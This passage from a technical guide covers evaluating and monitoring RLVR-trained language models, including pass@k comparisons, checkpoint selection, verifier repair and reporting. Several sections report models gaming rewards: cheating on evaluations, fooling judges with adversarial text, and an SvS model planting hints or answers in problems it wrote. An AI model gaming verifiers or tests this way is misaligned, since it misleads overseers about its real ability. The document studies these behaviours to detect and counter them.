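| Remove | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Count as successes | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Counting cheating attempts as failures measures how often the model does the intended task. It may underestimate what the model could do without cheating, because some of those attempts might otherwise have succeeded. Removing them means assuming they would have succeeded at the same rate as the rest, which is doubtful if the model tends to cheat when an honest attempt is going badly. Removal also leaves fewer samples on the problems where the model cheats most, possibly fewer than k. Counting cheating attempts as successes gives the model credit for the behaviour the evaluation is meant to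 detect.

When comparing a base model with its RLVR version, the evaluator should therefore count detected cheating as failure for both models in the main score. The evaluator should choose this rule before seeing the results and define what counts as cheating. The report should also give each model's cheating rate, the detection method and the scores under the other two rules. If the sign of the paired difference D(k) changes with the rule, the evaluation hasn't established which model is better at the task.

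## Monitoring a run, acting on the result and reporting it

An evaluator can run a small test at every checkpoint, but usually only one large comparison with the base model, and therefore needs two held-out sets. The evaluator uses the monitor set, which has about 200 problems, throughout the run. The final test set has about 1,000 problems, and the evaluator doesn't use it until after choosing the checkpoint to report.

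### A schedule and its cost

| Stage | What to measure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Contamination; verifier errors on the base model's responses to training problems | 16 responses per audited problem |
| Every checkpoint | pass@1 to pass@16 on the monitor set, share of responses cut off, number of distinct answers | 200 problems × 16 responses |
| Every checkpoint | Independent grades for stored training rollouts | 500 rollouts from different problems |
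| Base model and four later checkpoints | pass@128 on hard problems outside the final test set | 50 problems × 128 responses |
| After choosing a checkpoint | Base and trained model on the final test set | 1,060 problems × 128 responses each |

With 20 checkpoints, including the base model, the monitor set takes 200 × 16 × 20 = 64,000 responses. The final comparison takes 1,060 × 128 × 2 = 271,360. Checking the hard problems adds 32,000, and finding them might take another 32,000 (64 base-model responses to each of 500 candidates). The total, excluding the verifier audit, is about 400,000 responses, or 3.2 billion tokens at an average of 8,000 per response.

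Training usually generates far more responses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 5.3 million over 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts, so this plan would have added about 7.5%. In a run of 1,000 steps with 2,048 rollouts each, the size that Zhou lists, it would add about 20%. Regrading needs no new responses because the training software has already stored the rollouts, but the independent grader has to score 10,000 of them.

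### What the cheap monitor can detect

In Yang's comparison of DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model, the change in success rate had a standard deviation of roughly 0.13 across problems. With that spread and 16 responses per problem, the monitor's estimate of the change in pass@1 would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. The monitor would clearly detect a gain like DeepScaleR's 7.6 points but could easily miss a gain of 2 points.

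The estimate at k = 16 is noisier, because each problem then counts as either solved or unsolved. If the two models differ on 20 of the 200 problems, the standard error is about 2.2 points. The monitor can't estimate pass@128. DeepScaleR lost only 2 points at pass@128, and detecting a loss that small takes something like the final comparison.

The hard problems give an earlier warning of large losses. If the base model solves each of the 50 with probability 0.02 per attempt, it should solve about 46 of them given 128 attempts at each. If training cuts that probability to 0.002, the trained model should solve only about 11. This check can't estimate the average loss across a benchmark, since it covers only problems chosen for their difficulty.

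Regrading 500 rollouts per checkpoint would reliably show a rise in false positives from 5% to 10% of all rollouts, but not a rise from 5% to 6%. A rare hack may not appear in the sample, so the evaluator should also search the stored responses for repeated phrases or unusual file edits.

All checkpoints should answer the same monitor problems under the same settings. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) did this by sampling 32 responses to each of 500 problems at five checkpoints, with the same sampling seed within each run. Across five training runs, they measured a 2.4-point fall in pass@1, with a 95% margin of about half a point. That margin covers variation between runs but not the choice of problems, since every run used MATH-500.

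### Choosing a checkpoint and deciding when to stop

The highest score among many checkpoints is partly due to luck. If 20 checkpoints had the same true accuracy, sampling noise alone would put the best monitor-set score about 1 point above that accuracy. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on the final test set removes this bias, but only if that set played no part in the choice.

In *Beyond Pass@1*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a new training method with standard RLVR on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They selected checkpoints by their average score on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and their main results are pass@32 gains of 18.3 and 22.8 points on those same exams. The average gain on the four other benchmarks was 2.5 points. Selection probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because standard RLVR had the same advantage, but it inflates both models' AIME scores by an unknown amount. Another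 possible reason for the larger AIME gains is that AIME answers are whole numbers, like those in the training set.

A simple rule, fixed before training, avoids this problem:

1. Average the monitor's pass@1 over each set of three consecutive checkpoints.
2. Find the best average, then take the middle checkpoint of the earliest set within 1 point of it.
3. If coverage matters for the intended use, reject checkpoints that lose more hard problems than an agreed limit.
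4. Run the final comparison once and report it, whatever the result.

An evaluator who dislikes the final result and picks another checkpoint needs a new final test set. The 1-point tolerance makes choosing an earlier checkpoint more likely, and earlier checkpoints often have better coverage. In one of Zhou's runs, pass@1 was 25.0% at both step 300 and step 1,000, while pass@256 fell from 70.2% to 68.4%. Zhou's figures have the problems described earlier, but Yue and colleagues also found that most of the pass@1 gain came early and most of the coverage loss came late.

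Longer training doesn't always reduce coverage. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) measured the expected best score among 128 programs. On CodeContests, this score declined when reinforcement learning ran for longer. But on LiveCodeBench, a run with extra optimiser steps had the highest score, although longer training could still reduce coverage at larger k.

A run can stop when the three-checkpoint average has risen by less than 1 point over the last five checkpoints. A flat training reward alone is not a reason to stop, since the model trained on a single sail problem kept improving long after its reward levelled off. If false positives become more common at two checkpoints in a row, the team should pause the run to read the responses.

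### If the model is hacking the verifier

Repairing the verifier removes the incentive to hack, and a few repairs can eliminate many of the false positives. According to Gupta and Joshi, fixing the 18 worst test suites in Zhang's set of 250 programming tasks removed about half of the rewarded false positives. In another study they reviewed, an automated loop repaired 9 of 11 hackable programming tasks for $3.60. But repairs can introduce errors. When language models wrote repair tests, 61.9% of the tests wrongly rejected the reference solution, so every repaired suite needs to be run on code known to be correct.

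Judges are harder to repair because the model can find new weaknesses. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on text that had fooled it. This cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 across ten runs, but a new search still found text that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi count only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

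After a repair, training should restart from a checkpoint saved before the hack spread. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested replacing the faulty verifier with an exact checker at regular intervals. Using the checker every 10 steps turned plateaus into delays. Preventing collapse required using it every 2 steps, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. If the model learned the hack from examples before RLVR, the team should remove those examples and repeat the fine-tuning, as Khalifa and colleagues did.

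When a full repair is too difficult, an independent grader can check some of the accepted responses during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses these audits to correct the update. Let g be the gradient of the verifier's acceptance rate and h the gradient of the probability of the hacks the audits have found. The method adds this correction to the ordinary update:

correction = −λ · [h − (h · g / ‖g‖²) g]

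The term in brackets is h minus its component along g, so to first order the correction doesn't change the acceptance rate. Accepted responses are either correct or hacks, so if the verifier accepts every correct response, any reduction in hacks from the correction comes with an equal increase in correct responses. Subtracting h itself can reduce both hacks and correct responses, as happened at first in the paper's smaller experiments.

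The guarantee also requires the audits to cover the hacks the model produces, and λ to be large enough to outweigh the reward for hacking. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses was enough in the small digit experiment. In a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, the same rate would mean about 670,000 audits if the verifier accepted half of the rollouts. That is too many for people to do, but a program that uses little compute could do them.

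### If the model is memorising training problems

The model sees each problem less often when the training set is larger or its problems are replaced during the run. Liang and colleagues compared training on 12,000 competition problems with training on the same problems plus 36,000 rephrased ones. They replaced the rephrased problems with similar ones at step 300. With the larger set, entropy fell more slowly, and pass@32 improved, especially around the replacement. However, rephrasing with another language model can change a problem's meaning and make its recorded answer wrong.

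New problems should also vary in form. Liang and colleagues used their method to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 17,000 problems whose answers were all whole numbers. The model scored 75.6% on MATH-500, compared with 87.0% after standard RLVR on the same training problems. Adding 8,000 problems with other kinds of answers raised their method's score to 88.6%. If no new problems are available, the best option is to stop training earlier.

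### If training mainly shifted probability mass

Shifting probability toward correct answers may be what an application needs. A tutoring system that gives one answer should use a trained model like DeepScaleR, since a loss that appears only after dozens of attempts never affects its users. Coverage matters more when a program can pick out a correct attempt, as in formal proofs or code with thorough tests. It also matters if the team plans another round of RLVR, because the model can only be rewarded for answers it sometimes produces.

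A system with a reliable checker can also use both models. In Yang's test, the base model solved 33 problems that DeepScaleR missed in 128 attempts, so sending DeepScaleR's failures to the base model would recover some of them without more training. This requires storing a second model and making extra attempts on the hardest problems.

A single model that has to do both jobs needs to keep its coverage without giving up reliability. Liu considers training that maximises pass@1 while preventing every problem's success rate from falling below a fraction γ of its original value. Setting γ = 0 gives no protection, while γ = 1 stops any problem from getting worse but, under the theorem's assumptions, also stops pass@1 from improving. Real training may not face that limit. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), ordinary GRPO raised a 1.7-billion-parameter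 model's pass@1 from 19.2% to 42.6% and its pass@32 from 62.7% to 69.4%. The paper's own method reached 46.6% and 73.9%. The results cover one training seed and stop at k = 32, so a crossover at larger k remains possible.

### Training on synthesised variants

Liang and colleagues' method, SvS, has the model write new training problems. When the model solves a problem only occasionally, SvS prompts it with one of its own correct solutions to write a different problem with the same answer. The model then attempts the new problem, with the original answer as the reference, so nobody has to label a new answer.

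At first, the model earned a reward for writing any problem it could solve at least once. It exploited this by putting hints, or even the answer, into the problem. The final version rewards a new problem only if the model solves it on some attempts but not all, which excludes trivial or impossible problems.

The table gives averages over six difficult benchmarks for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on the 17,000 whole-number problems.

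| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLVR | 22.5% | 44.6% |
| Standard RLVR, extended to match SvS | 24.6% | 46.3% |
| Extra attempts at difficult problems | 21.7% | 50.9% |
| SvS | 27.9% | 53.1% |

Extra attempts at difficult problems, without any new problems, produced about three quarters of the gain in pass@32 but slightly lowered pass@1. The new problems therefore seem to matter most for reliability. At k = 32, SvS did worse than standard RLVR on both parts of OlymMATH, by 3.7 and 1.6 points. A separate run on the 12,000 competition problems gives stronger support for SvS, with an average gain of 15.3 points in pass@32 on the four benchmarks other than AIME.

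The study also compared the models at k up to 1,024. On MATH-500, standard RLVR fell behind the initial model at large k, while SvS stayed ahead. On the AIME exams, both methods stayed ahead of the initial model at every k.

### Anchoring to the base model on hard problems

Zhou's method, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, is meant to protect answers that the base model finds only rarely. The base model first attempts each training problem eight times. If any attempt is correct, GRPO trains on that problem as usual. If all eight fail, training omits the reward for that problem and instead penalises the model for moving away from the base model's responses. In Zhou's experiment, this protected about 70% of the training problems.

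Averaged over three seeds, anchoring raised pass@1 from 25.1% to 29.0% compared with GRPO, and pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0%. The base model's pass@256 was 69.1%. Single runs with other remedies had smaller effects:

| Run | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| KL penalty on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| Entropy bonus | 22.9% | 70.8% |
| Leaving out the protected problems | 26.7% | 70.5% |
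| Anchoring | 28.8% | 73.2% |

Simply leaving out the protected problems produced more than 40% of the gain at both values of k, so a large part of the benefit may come from training on fewer hard problems and not from the anchor. Eight attempts are also too few to distinguish problems the model rarely solves from those it can't solve. With a success rate of 0.05, all eight attempts usually fail, and the method then gives up any reward the model could have earned on that problem. The penalty uses the trained model's own responses, so it can't restore an answer the model has stopped producing.

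Zhou says that anchoring adds only 1.0% to the number of sampled responses. That would be right if anchoring refreshed one batch of 256 problems every 100 steps, but refreshing 2,000 problems each time would add 7.8%. The inconsistent counts in Zhou's results are a larger concern. Anchoring is a plausible idea to test, but it isn't an established remedy until another group reproduces the gains.

### Using pass@k as the training objective

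Ordinary RLVR rewards each attempt separately, which optimises pass@1. Some methods optimise pass@k instead. For a problem with success rate p, differentiating 1 − (1 − p)^k with respect to the model's parameters gives

gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × gradient of p

For a single problem, the pass@k gradient therefore points in the same direction as the pass@1 gradient and differs only in size. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) interprets the weight as k times the probability that k − 1 other attempts all fail, which is the only case where one more success matters.

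| Success rate p | Weight at k = 8 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.46 |
| 0.10 | 3.83 |
| 0.25 | 1.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.0000008 |

Pass@8 gives more weight than pass@1 to problems with a success rate below about 0.26, and almost no weight to problems the model usually solves.

Walder and Karkhanis turn this into rewards for a group of n attempts. A correct attempt earns k/n, and a wrong one earns k/n times the estimated pass@(k − 1) of the other attempts. With n = 8 and k = 4, if only one attempt is correct, it earns 0.5 and each of the others earns 0.21. If five or more are correct, any four attempts must include a success, so all eight earn 0.5 and comparing them provides no training signal. If none are correct, all eight earn zero.

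Yu argues that pass@k is useful for diagnosis but unsuitable as an objective because it provides no learning signal when every sample in a group is wrong. The weight on the gradient of p is largest when p is close to zero, but the optimiser has to estimate that gradient from sampled successes. At p = 0.001, a group of 16 samples contains no success 98% of the time, and the estimated gradient is then zero even with a weight of 8. Walder and Karkhanis report that their objective restarted learning on difficult tasks where pass@1 training had stalled. The two claims are compatible if successes on those tasks were rare but still appeared in some groups.

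The change in weights can also lower pass@1, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Suppose the model solves an easy problem with probability 0.90 and a hard one with probability 0.05, and an update raises the hard problem's probability to 0.10 but lowers the easy one's to 0.80. Average pass@1 falls from 0.475 to 0.450, while average pass@8 rises from 0.67 to 0.78. Training for pass@8 would make this update, while training for pass@1 would make the opposite one.

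Barakat and colleagues show that this conflict requires the gradients of low-success problems to oppose the average pass@1 gradient. They found this in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but they measured only very easy and very hard problems, which probably exaggerates the opposition. In their training experiment, the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients were nearly unrelated at the start but increasingly opposed each other as pass@1 fell.

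| Model | Comparison | Change in pass@1 | Change at larger k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Training with k = 8 instead of k = 1 | −1.55 points | +5.78 points at k = 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Training with k = 8 instead of k = 1 | −2.52 points | +5.05 points at k = 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | After training with k = 8 instead of before | −2.40 points | +1.65 points at k = 8 |

The Gemma and Llama results come from Walder and Karkhanis, and the Qwen result from Barakat and colleagues. The Qwen comparison has no matching run trained for pass@1, so it doesn't show how much better ordinary RLVR would have done. None of these results covers the larger values of k at which crossovers usually appear. Walder and Karkhanis also report that changing k gradually during training can improve both pass@1 and pass@k.

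Optimising pass@k for one value of k may not be the best way to improve it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises the logarithm of p, which gives each problem a weight of 1/p. This combines the pass@k objectives for every k, because dividing each objective's weight by k and adding up the results gives 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, which equals 1/p. The method had a higher pass@k than Walder and Karkhanis's at every k tested, including k = 16, which theirs optimised directly. It still needs correct samples, so it doesn't solve the problem of groups in which every answer is wrong.

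### A reporting checklist

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey proposes a reporting protocol for studies of verifier errors. The table combines the protocol's main items with the information a reader needs to check a pass@k comparison. The sampling and prompt settings listed earlier belong in the report too.

| Topic | Items in the survey's protocol | Additional items for pass@k |
|---|---|---|
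| Verifier | Name, version and answer-extraction settings; separate description of the evaluation grader | Treatment of cheating and unfinished responses |
| Verifier errors | False-positive and false-negative rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training; attempts to fool judges | False positives as a share of all rollouts; number of responses that people read |
| Training | True reward beside the training reward; final and best checkpoints; variation between seeds | Number of checkpoints compared; selection rule and the problems it used |
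| Evaluation | pass@1 and pass@k; several model families; random-reward and format-reward runs; new benchmarks and a contamination test | Samples per problem; D(k) with a simultaneous band; margin for calling a curve flat |
| Individual problems | Results by problem and category | Correct counts for both models; problems gained and lost |
| Data and release | Checked reference answers; filtered fine-tuning data; code and verifier decisions | Stored responses for disputed problems |

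The survey advises against using entropy as a sign that training is healthy. For methods without reference answers, such as rewarding agreement with the model's majority answer, it also recommends that authors compare the rewards with true correctness.

Results for individual problems take little space and can show changes that averages hide. In one study of training without reference answers, three models together lost 21.6% of problems and gained only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose. Published counts also let readers check a paper's totals. Zhou's release plan includes counts for every problem, which are needed to resolve the contradiction in the reported losses.

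### What developers' model reports need to disclose

Research papers often omit much of this information. Gupta and Joshi found that authors rarely describe a verifier in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors. Of the 46 training studies they reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model, so even complete reports would provide little evidence about other model families.

Outsiders usually can't sample the version of a commercial model from before RLVR. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested the released model. To find out whether RLVR increased the cheating that METR detected, outsiders would need to give the earlier version the same tasks. METR's result also can't show how often the model fooled its training verifiers, since those may have had different weaknesses.

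A model report that gives benchmark scores only for the finished model leaves out most of the evidence needed to tell new ability from greater reliability or reward hacking. Readers also need pass@1 and pass@k from before and after RLVR on the same held-out problems, with the number of samples and the method used to remove overlap with the training data. To assess reward hacking, they need the training verifiers' false-positive rates at the start and end of the run, and they need to know whether the published scores came from the training verifier or an independent grader.
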